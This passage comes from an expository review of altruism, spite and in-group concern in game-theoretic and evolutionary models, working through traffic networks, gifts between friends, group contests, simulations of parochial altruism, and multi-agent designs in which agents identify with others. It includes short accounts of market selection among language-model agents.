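2. Every driver may use every route.
3. Drivers may combine the roads into any route that the network physically allows.

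The third condition rules out hidden versions of Braess's paradox, in which opening an extra road can slow everyone down. The second rules out Hill and Brown's example with two units of traffic, in which drivers on one road may not continue onto another that connects to it. In that example, the total is 4 when everyone is selfish and 5 when half are altruistic, even though both groups have the same routes available. A planner with a fleet of altruistic cars would therefore need to check the traffic rules as well as the road map.

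Caring only about one's own group can also add to congestion. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* discusses work by Hayrapetyan and colleagues in which each group of drivers minimises its members' combined cost. In some networks, this leads to worse equilibria than when each driver acts selfishly.

### Gifts along chains of friends

In the traffic models, an altruist cares equally about everyone on the road. *Altruism in Networks* (Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet, 2017) instead studies people who care only about their direct friends and may give money to those poorer than themselves, though the money can still reach strangers.

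Suppose Ann has 70 and is friends with Ben, who is friends with Cal. Ben and Cal have nothing, and Ann and Cal have never met. Each person's well-being is the logarithm of what they spend, and each gives a friend's well-being a weight of w = 0.5. An extra unit of money is worth 1/spending to whoever gets it, so a donor gives until the friend spends half as much as the donor. Ann gives 30 to Ben and keeps 40. Ben keeps 20 and gives 10 to Cal. Ann gives Cal's welfare no weight, but she still supports Cal because she gives Ben more when his giving leaves him poorer. Cal ends up spending a quarter of what Ann spends, as if she cared about Cal directly with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

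Ben is what Bourlès and colleagues call a transfer intermediary. In a seminar on the same model, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet (2016) explained that such chains arise when friends of friends are not friends, and that money travels along the shortest paths. In a supplement, Bourlès and colleagues relate these gifts to the classical problem of shipping goods through a network at the lowest total cost.

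When one person's income rises, everyone in the network benefits, or at least nobody is worse off. If Ann had 77 instead of 70, the three would spend 44, 22 and 11. Small changes in who earns the money don't change what anyone spends, as long as the same people keep giving. If Ann earned 65 of the original 70 and Ben earned 5, Ann would give Ben 25 instead of 30. Bourlès and colleagues therefore say that people linked by gifts are like a community that pools its income.

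More equal incomes can nevertheless make spending less equal. Suppose a fourth person, Dan, has 60 and no friends. Moving 5 from Ann to Dan makes incomes more equal, since both now have 65. But Dan was already the biggest spender and keeps the extra money, while Ann, Ben and Cal all spend less. New friendships can also increase inequality, for example when a donor helps a new friend and gives less to an old one who is poorer.

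The same chains provide a kind of insurance, since a person who loses income receives more from friends or gives less to them. According to *Altruism and Risk Sharing in Networks*, by Perez-Richet, Bramoulle and Bourles, the amount of insurance depends on the average length of the paths between people. In the example, each extra link halves what the next person spends, so someone five links from Ann would spend about 3% as much as she does.

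## Conflict between groups: contest theory and evolutionary simulations

When two sides compete for a prize that only one can have, much of their effort is wasted, because it affects who gets the prize without making it larger. Caring about the other side reduces this waste, but caring about one's own side can increase it. Even so, concern for one's own side may be the kind that survives, because groups whose members fight for one another tend to beat groups whose members don't.

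### A contest between two individuals

In a standard model named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Suppose two firms lobby for a contract worth 100, and one spends x while the other spends y. The first firm's expected material payoff is 100x/(x + y) − x, and each extra unit it spends raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)². If it has an altruism weight of w, winning is worth only 100(1 − w) to it, because its rival loses whatever it gains. It therefore spends until:

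100(1 − w) × y/(x + y)² = 1

In equilibrium both firms spend the same amount, so y/(x + y)² equals 1/(4x) and each firm spends 25(1 − w). Two selfish firms (w = 0) spend 25 each, and each has an expected payoff of 50 − 25 = 25. If w = 0.5, each firm spends 12.5 and its expected payoff rises to 37.5. Spiteful firms with w = −0.5 spend 37.5 each, which lowers the expected payoff to 12.5.

In *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023) prove that, under mild conditions on costs, mutual altruism always raises the contestants' total material payoff and mutual spite always lowers it, even if one contestant has higher costs than the other. They note that in some other games, a little altruism can hurt both players. It makes no difference whether contestants care about each other's costs, because neither controls what the other spends. Two firms that own shares in each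 other would behave like altruists, and a firm would behave spitefully if its rival's success would harm it in later contests.

### Two groups

Now suppose that two groups of n members compete, and that victory pays v to every member of the winning group, whether or not that member helped. Each member chooses how much effort to make, and the efforts within a group add up. Members put a weight of g on each team-mate's payoff and o on each outsider's. If a member's group wins, the member gains v, the n − 1 team-mates gain v each, and the n outsiders miss out on v each. The member therefore values victory at v(1 + g(n − 1) − on). Putting this in place of 100(1 − w) in the previous calculation gives each group's total effort:

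effort = v × (1 + g(n − 1) − on)/4

If the bracket is negative, effort is zero. The table shows the results for n = 5 and v = 20.

| Members' concerns | g | o | Effort per group | Average payoff per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only themselves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Everyone else, at half weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Everyone else, at full weight | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Team-mates at full weight, outsiders not at all | 1 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
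| Team-mates at full weight, with spite towards outsiders | 1 | −0.5 | 37.5 | 2.5 |
| Themselves, with spite towards outsiders | 0 | −0.8 | 25 | 5 |

When members care about their team-mates as much as themselves, the groups fight five times as hard as selfish groups, even though nobody wishes the outsiders harm. Members who didn't care about their team-mates would need a spite of 0.8 towards outsiders to fight as hard, so how hard two groups fight is weak evidence of whether they hate each other. If members put the same weight w on everyone else, in either group, the bracket becomes 1 − w, and the groups behave like two individuals who each put weight w on the other.

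Concern for outsiders lowers effort, but members who care fully for their team-mates need o = 0.8 to bring it back down to the selfish level. Chen and Li's average estimates for people who were ahead correspond to about g = 0.90 and o = 0.48, which would give an effort of 11. Their estimates for people who were behind would give about 7.5. These weights come from two-person games and may not carry over to contests, but they suggest that people who wish outsiders well could still fight harder than selfish people.

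The formula assumes groups of equal size whose members all have the same weights and know this. It also assumes that each unit of effort is equally burdensome. If each unit were more burdensome than the last, a large group could spread the burden and would make more effort in total. Most importantly, the formula treats effort as pure waste, but when rival firms compete by cutting prices, their customers benefit. Firms that cared about each other would in effect be colluding.

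For selfish members, the formula gives an effort of v/4 whatever the size of the group, because a larger group also has more free-riders. In *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (2010), however, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues found that laboratory groups spent much more than individuals. Concern for team-mates could explain that difference, but not why individuals also spent more than the selfish prediction.

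### Why solidarity spreads although it harms everyone

When one group's members care fully for their team-mates and the other group's members are selfish, the caring group makes an effort of 13.9 and the selfish group 2.8. The caring group therefore wins five times in six. The table shows the average payoff per member, with the row group's payoff first.

| | Other group is selfish | Other group cares for team-mates |
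|---|---|---|
| **Group is selfish** | 9, 9 | 2.8, 13.9 |
| **Group cares for team-mates** | 13.9, 2.8 | 5, 5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between groups, in which caring only for team-mates counts as defecting. A group whose members cared equally about everyone would make no effort and lose to a selfish group that made even a slight effort.

Within a group, however, a selfish member does better than caring ones. A lone selfish member contributes no effort, and the other four raise theirs from 5 to 6.25 each. Against another caring group, the selfish member's expected payoff is 10, while each of the others expects 3.75. Solidarity can therefore spread only if its advantage in contests between groups outweighs its disadvantage within them.

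### Parochial altruism and war

According to Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, the idea that human generosity and human warfare evolved together goes back to Darwin. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, tested whether it could work in a simulation. Their population consists of 20 groups, each with 26 members of breeding age. Each member is either altruistic or not and either parochial or tolerant, which makes four types. A generation proceeds as follows:

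1. Each group meets another. The more parochial members the two groups have, the likelier the meeting is to be hostile.
2. A hostile meeting may lead to war, with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. Only parochial altruists fight, and the group with more of them is likelier to win.
3. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. The losing side also loses some of its other members, and more of them the more unequal the groups were. Children of the winners take the places of the dead.
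4. If the meeting is peaceful, each tolerant member gains 0.001 for every tolerant member of the other group.
5. Within each group, every altruist pays 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share.
6. Members have children in proportion to their payoffs, and a quarter of the new generation moves to another group.

Selection within groups works against both altruism and parochialism, because an altruist recovers less than a tenth of its contribution and parochial members miss the gains from peaceful meetings between groups. Choi and Bowles found that neither trait would survive without the other. Altruists who won't fight gain nothing from war, and parochial members who won't risk their lives provoke wars without helping to win them.

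Over many thousands of generations, the simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of members were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds were parochial altruists, three quarters of meetings were hostile, and 3.6% of the population died in war each generation. Choi and Bowles cite estimates of war deaths in early human societies that are more than three times as high, so the result does not depend on an implausibly high death rate. The population could switch from one state to the other in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

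Wars were most frequent when parochial altruists made up 40 to 70% of the population, because groups were then often unevenly matched. Above that range, groups were more equal and hostile meetings less often turned into war. Larger groups and more migration reduced both war and parochial altruism by making the groups more alike.

Everyone would do better than in either of these states if all were tolerant and altruistic. Each member would then receive 0.02 − 0.01 + 0.026 = 0.036 per generation, compared with 0.026 among tolerant non-altruists and 0.01 among parochial altruists, even before counting war deaths. But tolerant altruists cannot last, because free-riders spread among them and there are no wars to eliminate groups with many free-riders.

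Choi and Bowles have no evidence that genes for altruism or parochialism exist, and they note that teaching and experience can redirect or override people's parochialism. The agents in their simulation follow fixed rules rather than maximising a utility. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* describes the two traits as separate preferences, one about oneself and one's group and the other about one's group and outsiders. These preferences resemble the weights g and o. But in the contest model, members with g = 1 fight even if they feel nothing towards outsiders, whereas in Choi and Bowles's simulation, altruists fight only if they are also parochial.

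### Favouritism without war

Favouritism can also spread in simulations without war. In a well-known 2006 model, Hammond and Axelrod placed agents on a grid and gave each one a visible group label, a rule for dealing with its own group and a rule for dealing with other groups. Each rule is either to help or not to help, so there are four strategies: help everyone, help nobody, help only insiders, or help only outsiders. Neighbours play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and agents with higher payoffs have more offspring, which settle next to their parents and usually inherit their label and rules. About three quarters of the agents ended up helping only insiders, a strategy Hammond and Axelrod called ethnocentrism.

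Hammond and Axelrod concluded that in-group favouritism lets groups sustain cooperation where selfish agents would all defect. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, removed the groups from the model and found that even more cooperation evolved. The results also depended on Hammond and Axelrod's assumptions about geography. Cooperation probably survives without groups because offspring live next to their parents, so cooperators mostly have cooperators as neighbours and benefit from one another's help. If so, the model explains how favouritism could become common, but it doesn't show that cooperation needs it.

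### Meeting one's own kind

Alger and Weibull studied this tendency of similar agents to meet, known as assortative matching, more generally. Suppose a few agents with a new preference appear in a large population. Each of them meets another agent of its own kind with probability σ, and otherwise meets an ordinary member of the population. For interactions between full siblings, σ is 1/2. In 2013 they proved that, under certain conditions, the surviving preference is that of a moralist, who gives a weight of 1 − σ to its own material payoff and σ to the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way. Newcomers cannot do better than a population that already chooses the action with the highest payoff under this kind of matching.

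Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, argue that the surviving preference behaves like ordinary altruism with w = σ. They show that the theorem can fail when agents randomise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, with σ = 1/2, moralists who consider only the two pure actions always cooperate, and each gets 6. A newcomer meets moralists half the time and its own kind the other half. If it always defects, it gets 10 from moralists and 1 from its own kind, an average of 5.5, so it dies out. But if it cooperates with probability 2/3, it expects 7.33 from moralists and 5 from its own kind, an average of 6.17, so it spreads.

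In this game, the population that no newcomer can beat cooperates seven times in nine, as do two altruists with w = 0.5 when they randomise. Moralists who evaluate whole randomised plans rather than single actions behave the same way. Akdeniz and colleagues prove that any equilibrium among these moralists is also an equilibrium among altruists, but altruists can have additional equilibria, some of which newcomers can invade.

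Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that assortative matching explains human morality. People are no more likely than many other animals to interact with relatives, and human morality extends to strangers. The theory's other main assumption is that agents cannot see one another's preferences, but people are unusually good at working out what others want.

Selection can favour spite towards members of one's own group when agents compete with them for a limited number of places. In the model in *Evolutionary Foundations of Morality and Other-regard* (Alger, 2024), group members earn material payoffs and their offspring then compete for places, mostly in the same group, so a neighbour's success threatens one's own offspring. War counteracts this because richer groups are more likely to win. In groups of ten with a quarter of the offspring leaving, the formula gives a weight of −0.54 on group members'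 payoffs when there is no war. The weight rises to zero when a group's chance of war is about 11% per generation, and to +0.77 when that chance is 30%. The surviving preference also includes a moralist's concern, and the result assumes that payoffs have only a small effect on survival. War promotes concern within groups in this model too, although the model does not assume that some members are hostile to outsiders.

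### Identity fusion

Psychologists use the term identity fusion for a bond so strong that a person's own identity overlaps with the group's, and they link it to extreme self-sacrifice. *The evolution of strongly-held group identities through agent-based cooperation* (Whitaker, Colombo and Dunham, 2021) simulates how such bonds might spread among 100 unrelated agents. In each game, one agent decides whether to give up some of its own payoff so that another gains a larger amount, based on how the other's reputation compares with its own.

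Each agent also has a fusion level f between 0 and 1, and other fused agents judge it by a mixture of two reputations:

perceived reputation = (1 − f) × own reputation + f × group's reputation

Both reputations range from −5 to 5. An agent that never helps might have a reputation of −5, but if f = 0.8 and its group has a reputation of 5, it appears to have a reputation of 3. Whitaker and colleagues found that agents that refused to help took advantage of this. Fusion and cooperation rose together until these agents spread through the population, and then both collapsed.

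Fusion lasted when agents shunned hypocrites, meaning agents at least as fused as themselves that had done less for the group's reputation. Agents could refuse to help hypocrites, refuse to copy their strategies, or both. When they did both, average cooperation and fusion each exceeded 85%, largely regardless of how often agents met others at least as fused as themselves. Fusion lasted even when only the most strongly fused agents shunned hypocrites, as long as they mostly met similar agents. The system also tolerated mistakes in at least 20% of judgements about who was a hypocrite.

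Agents in this model cooperated readily without fusion, when each had only its own reputation. When at least half of the judgements about hypocrisy were random, fusion fell and cooperation rose. So fusion created an obstacle to cooperation, which shunning then removed. The simulation also has only one group. It models identity as a shared reputation, not as the weights on other people's payoffs used elsewhere, so a fused agent doesn't value the group's payoffs.

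### When others can see a preference

A preference can also benefit an agent because of how others react to it. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, distinguish a direct effect, which comes from the agent's own change in behaviour, from an indirect effect, which comes from the change in everyone else's. An agent that departs slightly from its payoff-maximising choice loses almost nothing directly, but may gain noticeably from others' reactions.

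In a simple example, two firms make the same product at no cost and sell it at a price of 12 minus their combined output. If both are selfish, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one raises its output to 4.1, it loses only 0.01 if the other doesn't react. But the other firm's best response is to cut its output by 0.05, which raises the price and adds about 0.2 to the first firm's profit. A firm known to be spiteful can count on this reaction, because its rival expects it to produce more. The table gives the first firm's profit for a spiteful weight of w = −1/3.

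| | Rival is selfish | Rival is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is selfish** | 16 | 12.96 |
| **Firm is spiteful** | 17.28 | 13.5 |

A firm earns more by being spiteful whichever type of rival it faces, so spite spreads, and both firms end up with profits of 13.5 instead of 16. In this market, selection stops when each firm puts a weight of −1/3 on its rival's profit, because neither firm could then earn more by becoming more or less spiteful.

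Whether selection favors altruism or spite depends on the game. Suppose instead that each unit one firm produces raises the other's price by 0.5 and lowers its own by 1. A firm known to be altruistic then produces more, which encourages its partner to produce more as well. Altruism spreads because of this response from the partner. Selection leads to w = 1/3, and each firm's profit rises from 64 to 67.5.

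In a companion paper, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), Heifetz and colleagues proved that in almost every game, an agent benefits from some departure from maximising its own payoff. The evenly matched lobbying contest is an exception. When both firms spend 25, a small change by one gives the other no reason to react. A firm with a visible spite of 0.5 would spend 36 against a selfish rival's 24. It would earn 24, compared with 25 if it were selfish, but its rival would earn only 16. Spite could therefore spread where survival depends on beating a particular rival rather than on doing well overall.

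Commitment of this kind works only if others can recognise the preference. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) reviews this literature and reports that selfish agents do at least as well as any others when matching is random and preferences are hidden. Visible signs of a preference also invite imitation, because if people trust those who look honest, selfish people gain by looking honest too.

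### From bred agents to designed ones

Simulations of human evolution can show which preferences would spread among AI agents if users or companies kept the agents that did best and replaced the rest. They cannot predict what AI agents will care about, because war does not select AI agents as it does in the simulations, and a designer can immediately give an agent any weights, however long they would have taken to evolve.

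Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, showed that a market can select language model agents in this way. They gave 20 agents the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but different instructions, and had them solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones, which received altered copies of the most profitable survivors' instructions. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When it charged for output length instead, outputs became about half as long and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although nothing in the market penalised accuracy. None of the agents knew the payment rule or received any feedback.

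Accuracy fell because it was correlated with long answers, which were selected against. Concern for others could disappear in the same way if it were correlated with a trait customers did not want to pay for, such as slow decisions. The experiment did not test this, because its agents never affected one another's tasks.

Pilgrim and colleagues also discuss a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes, in which language model agents played a donation game over ten generations and only the top-earning half survived each generation. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those based on GPT-4o. These models are now old, and the design could not separate the effect of selection from a bias in how each model wrote new strategies. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore ran a control without selection. Accuracy in the control drifted up to 67%, which makes the fall to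 10% under the charge for output more convincing as an effect of selection.

In the group contest, an agent that cares fully for its own side and not at all for outsiders wins more than a selfish or impartial one. Customers who chose agents by their results in negotiations, lawsuits or bidding wars might therefore select for this kind of loyalty, even though all the customers would be better off if no agent had it. Assortative matching could have the opposite effect, because if many customers use copies of the same model, those copies will often meet, and preferences that make them cooperate with each other will do better.

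In Ao and Wu's main model, each person chooses either an unrestricted AI agent or a "moral AI" that can only cooperate, and others can see the restriction. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation. If that satisfaction adds 5 to the payoff for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, conditional cooperators without a moral AI will cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. When moral AIs are available, the first conditional cooperator to adopt one gains if more than one person in eleven is a conditional cooperator, because the other conditional cooperators see the restriction and respond by cooperating.

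Selfish people also see it and exploit it. They earn more than the conditional cooperators, so their share of the population grows until too few conditional cooperators remain for anyone to want a moral AI. This leaves fewer conditional cooperators than before the technology arrived. Ao and Wu found that an AI that occasionally escapes its restriction can make this worse. Its users can sometimes defect, so it stays attractive for longer and selection against conditional cooperators continues.

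The outcome can change if people may refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unrestricted. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, then adopts a moral AI, and conditional cooperators no longer lose ground. Other equilibria still favour selfish people. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) reports a similar advantage for selective agents in simulated bargaining. When selection was strong, AI proposers that treated everyone kindly did not encourage simulated people to hold out for fair offers. A small number of proposers that discriminated between partners was enough to spread fairness through the population.

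## Simulations of agents with an elastic sense of self

A designer can set an agent's concerns directly instead of waiting for them to evolve. In *Computational Transcendence*, Deshmukh and Srinivasa (2022) made every agent in a simulated network identify with its neighbours, then tested whether the network would function and whether selfish agents could exploit it. Their model, which they call computational transcendence, is the one from the first section in which concern for others fades with distance.

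### The identity set and its payoffs

An agent's identity set contains everything it identifies with, including itself at distance 0. Two agents may place each other at different distances. The agent weights each payoff by γ^d, where d is called the semantic distance and γ the transcendence level. If each object o in the set receives a payoff π(o), the agent's utility is:

utility = (sum of γ^d(o) × π(o)) / (sum of γ^d(o))

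Anything can belong to the identity set if the designer can specify what it gains or loses from the agents' choices. For a group, Deshmukh and Srinivasa use the sum of the members' payoffs. This sum includes the agent's own payoff, so identifying with a group adds less concern for others than it seems to. An agent with γ = 1 that places the whole population at distance 1 maximises its own payoff plus the population's total payoff, which is equivalent to putting weight w = 1/2 on everyone else's payoffs. A cause such as human rights has no payoffs, so the designer has to invent a measure of how well the cause is doing.

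### The dilemma and the collusion game

The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 6, 10, 0 and 1 is the model's standard example. Srinivasa and Deshmukh calculated that cooperation becomes the better choice once γ exceeds 1/3, if the partner is at distance 1. They assumed that the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Leaving out the division by 1 + γ, which is the same for both choices, the expected utilities are:

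cooperate: 0.5 × (6 + 6γ) + 0.5 × 10γ

defect: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (1 + γ)

The first is larger when 15γ > 5, or γ > 1/3. But a partner that reasons the same way does not act at random. The threshold for γ rises to 0.59 if the partner cooperates nine times in ten, and to the 2/3 found earlier for altruists if the partner is certain to cooperate. Two agents with γ = 0.4 would both cooperate if each assumed that its partner acted at random, and each could then gain utility by defecting.

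Deshmukh and Srinivasa add a game in which three players each choose H or T.

| Players choosing T | Payoff to each player choosing H | Payoff to each player choosing T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | – | 18 |
| one | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| two | 2 | 10 | 22 |
| three | – | 0 | 0 |

They treat H as the responsible choice and T as collusion against the third player. Everyone choosing H is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone lowers their payoff from 6 to 1. Collusion by two players is also an equilibrium, because a colluder who switches to H drops from 10 to 6, and the excluded player drops from 2 to 0 by switching to T.

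Deshmukh and Srinivasa find that H becomes more attractive than T as γ rises. By their formula, this happens at γ = 1/9 when players identify with everyone and at γ = 1/3 when they identify only with those who make the same choice. These results again depend on the other players choosing at random, so T is risky because all three might choose it. Once two players have settled on T, identifying with everyone gives them a further reason to keep choosing it, because the total would fall from 22 to 13 if one of them switched.

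Deshmukh and Srinivasa acknowledge that collusion yields the larger total. They therefore judge outcomes by the Nash product, the three payoffs multiplied together, which is 216 for fair play and 200 for collusion. But their agents maximise weighted sums rather than this product. Even agents that maximised the product could get stuck in collusion, because if only one colluder switched to fair play, the product would fall from 200 to 36.

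Resentment by the excluded player could break up the collusion. Fehr and Schmidt's formula for several players averages the gaps between a player's payoff and each of the others', so getting 2 while two others get 10 is worth 2 − 8α. An excluded player with α above 1/4 would rather choose T and leave everyone with nothing. Collusion would then no longer be an equilibrium, but everyone choosing H still would be.

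### A network that depends on favours

The main experiment concerns 100 agents in a random network who send packets of data through one another. An agent whose packet arrives gains 10, and one whose packet gets lost loses 10. The intermediary pays a cost of 1 to forward a packet and receives nothing for it, so a selfish intermediary would drop every packet. The simulation runs as follows:

1. In each round, or epoch, the program creates 200 packets and picks a source, an intermediary and a destination for each at random.
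2. The intermediary calculates a utility for forwarding, (10γ^d − k)/(1 + γ^d), and one for dropping, −10γ^d/(1 + γ^d). Here d is its distance to the source and k is the cost of forwarding, which starts at 1.
3. It chooses at random, with a probability for each option proportional to e raised to that option's utility.
4. Each agent records the utility and the cost that it has had from each neighbour. The value of k then falls for agents whose utility exceeds their costs and rises for the others.
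5. At the end of the epoch, agents reduce their distance to neighbours that account for a larger share of their utility than of their costs, and increase it to the rest.
6. The process repeats until the distances hardly change.

Deshmukh and Srinivasa call the intermediary's benefit of 10γ^d virtual utility. It comes from identifying with the source, while the cost of forwarding is real. Virtual utility also counts in step 5, so an agent can move closer to a neighbour by helping it, even if the neighbour does nothing in return.

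Forwarding increased rapidly with γ and reached 100%. This dilemma is much easier than the two-player one because forwarding lowers the agent's payoff by 1 but makes a difference of 20 to the source's. An agent therefore prefers to forward once the weight it gives the source exceeds 1/20. The table shows the chance of forwarding, calculated from the formulas with k = 1.

| Weight on the source's payoff (γ^d) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
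|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of forwarding | 27% | 50% | 71% | 92% | 99.8% |

The random element explains why even agents with no concern for others forward a quarter of the packets. It also means that dividing by the sum of the weights now affects how often agents forward, since the chance of forwarding depends on how far apart the two utilities are as well as on which is larger.

In a second version, agents adjust γ too. Each compares the net utility it has received from others, R, with the net utility it has given them, G, and then changes γ by a small multiple of:

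1/(1 + e^−(R − G))

Almost all packets got through in the end, whatever the initial γ. Agents that started with a low γ ended with an average γ of about 0.6, though this varied considerably, and those that started with a high γ ended even higher.

Deshmukh and Srinivasa conclude that designers don't need to choose the right level of γ in advance. But the expression above is always positive, so the published rule can only raise γ. Even an agent that has given far more than it received slowly increases its γ, though one might expect it to become more guarded. The finding that agents come to identify more with one another is therefore largely a result of the rule. *You Only Align Once* (2026) uses a rule that works in both directions. Its simulated agents have an "identity leaning" between −1 (selfish) and 1 (altruistic), which rises by up to 0.1 when they are treated fairly and falls by up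 to 0.1 when they are exploited.

### Selfish agents in the network

In their first paper, Srinivasa and Deshmukh asked whether a small group of agents that identify with nobody could invade a population of agents that identify with others. They replaced the best-connected 20% of the network with selfish agents, which they call adversaries. The other agents had a fixed γ and could defend themselves only by increasing their distance to neighbours that let them down.

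The non-adversarial agents placed adversaries further away than one another and continued to forward packets. Deshmukh and Srinivasa report that the overall share of forwarded packets hardly changed, although the network's total utility fell. The steady share is hard to reconcile with adversaries that never forward packets, because if they handle a fifth of the traffic and drop all of it, at least a fifth of the packets should be lost. Averaged over all the proportions of adversaries and levels of γ tested, about 79% of packets got through when only distances adapted and about 84% when γ adapted as well.

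The adversaries earned more than the agents they exploited, because others usually forwarded their packets and they forwarded none in return. The cooperative agents did better only when Deshmukh and Srinivasa added virtual utility to real payoffs. For example, when an agent with γ = 0.8 forwards a packet for an adversary at distance 1, it loses 1 and counts 8 in virtual utility, while the adversary gains 10. Deshmukh and Srinivasa acknowledge that nothing deters the adversaries and that virtual utility keeps the cooperators from becoming disillusioned.

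The defence is weak because an agent needs very little concern for a neighbour to forward its packets. With γ = 0.8 and a forwarding cost of 1, an agent prefers to drop a neighbour's packets only when the neighbour's distance exceeds 13. Distances start at 1, and the published rule changes a distance by at most 0.01 per update.

Deshmukh and Srinivasa call a network resilient if adversaries cannot exploit it so badly that its members lose their incentive to cooperate. This network is resilient by that definition, but only because its members' incentive includes pleasure at the adversaries' gains. If users instead copied whichever agents earned the most, as in the evolutionary models of the previous section, adversaries would spread. Everyone's payoffs fall as the proportion of adversaries rises, which Deshmukh and Srinivasa see as a disincentive for adversaries to become more numerous. But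 a single adversary would still lose by starting to forward packets, so the disincentive applies only to adversaries as a group. Deshmukh and Srinivasa suggest requiring a minimum γ, which avoids the problem if a designer controls every agent but not if outsiders can join the network.

### The comparison with reciprocity

Deshmukh and Srinivasa also compared their agents with ones that reciprocate. Each reciprocating agent starts with a random probability of forwarding, estimates its neighbours' probabilities and adopts a similar one. The reciprocating agents ended up dropping about half the packets, whereas agents with a high enough γ forwarded all of them.

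This comparison is unfair to reciprocity. The starting probabilities average 50%, and agents that merely imitate their neighbours have no reason to move away from that average. If they had started at 90%, they would probably have stayed near 90%. The designer chose a suitable γ for one population and could just as easily have chosen a cooperative start for the other. The imitators also copy the general behaviour around them, while reciprocity usually means helping only those who have helped. Being selective in this way matters most when some agents are selfish, but the comparison included no adversaries.

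Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2026), in *The Triad of Identity, Trust and Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*, used a better-known form of reciprocity. In their simulation, each of 25 agents repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with every other agent. One population plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. Deshmukh and colleagues note that such a population would keep cooperating indefinitely, so they made its members act at random 10% of the time. The tit-for-tat population then did about as badly as agents that always chose at random, while almost 60% of games between identifying agents ended in mutual cooperation.

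Tit-for-tat is known to handle random errors poorly, because one accidental defection sets off a series of retaliations. At this error rate, two tit-for-tat players both cooperate only a quarter of the time in the long run. The result therefore applies more to unforgiving reciprocity than to reciprocity in general.

Deshmukh and colleagues also extended the model to agents that do not know each other. An agent estimates its distance to a stranger by multiplying the distances along the shortest path between them and taking a root that depends on the number of links. If every link has a distance of 1, a stranger five links away is also at distance 1, so concern does not fade along the chain the way it did with gifts between friends of friends. Agents with no path between them give each other no weight.

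| Range of γ | Games ending in mutual cooperation | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.35 | 22% | 18,031 |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 64% | 26,125 |
| 0.65 to 0.95 | 83% | 27,803 |

Raising γ from low to medium increased rewards by 45%, and raising it from medium to high increased them by only another 6%. Rewards were spread fairly evenly among agents in a random network, but in two more realistic kinds, one with tight clusters and one with a few highly connected hubs, a few agents earned a lot and many earned little. Deshmukh and colleagues say that the model can mitigate exploitation, but all the agents in each simulation used the same strategy, so none of the simulations included exploiters.

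### Dividing a fixed sum

Identification has less effect when agents divide a sum than when they can increase it. In the ultimatum game, an agent that keeps a share x has a utility of (x + γ^d(1 − x))/(1 + γ^d), which rises with x whenever γ^d is below 1. *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game* shows that such a proposer keeps everything, however close it feels to the other player. The responder accepts because it shares in the proposer's gain and no division gives it a negative utility. This model values each unit of money equally for everyone. A proposer would share if extra money mattered less to the rich than to the poor, as in the model of gifts between friends.

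The paper's remedy is a fairness threshold, τ. Agents treat a share above τ as a gain and one below it as a loss, and they weigh losses more heavily. They judge the other player's share by the same threshold. With τ = 0.2, proposers close to the responder keep about half, and many offers succeed. With τ = 0.7, the two players cannot both be satisfied, and responders reject most offers. The paper describes a high threshold as odd in an agent that identifies strongly with its partner, like someone who loves their family but insists on 70% of the food.

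In a second version, the threshold therefore depends on the relationship, with τ = 1 − γ^d, so an agent demands less the closer it feels to its partner. This removes the oddity but, as in the packet network, puts an agent at a disadvantage when its attachment isn't returned. A responder that identifies completely with the proposer has a threshold of zero and accepts any offer, so a proposer that identifies with nobody keeps the whole sum.

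### Supply chains and traffic lights

*Modeling Application Scenarios for Responsible Autonomy using Computational Transcendence* (Deshmukh, Adivi and Srinivasa, 2023) applies the model to two practical problems. In one, a supply chain intermediary decides whether to ship the orders it holds or wait for more. Shipping is expensive for the intermediary, while waiting costs it little but delays the sellers' orders. A selfish intermediary ships only when storage has become more expensive than shipping. As γ rose, intermediaries shipped sooner, so average delays fell and total costs increased. Total utility also rose, but this is less informative because the agents' totals include a share of the sellers' payoffs that grows with γ.

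The other problem concerns traffic lights at four connected junctions. Lights that identified with their neighbours produced shorter waits and higher speeds than lights that gave priority to the longest queue or the longest wait. But the identifying lights also took account of traffic arriving from neighbouring junctions, while the others used only queues or waiting times at their own junction, so the improvement may have come from this extra information. A selfish light with the same information would have made a better comparison.

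### Identifying with a cause

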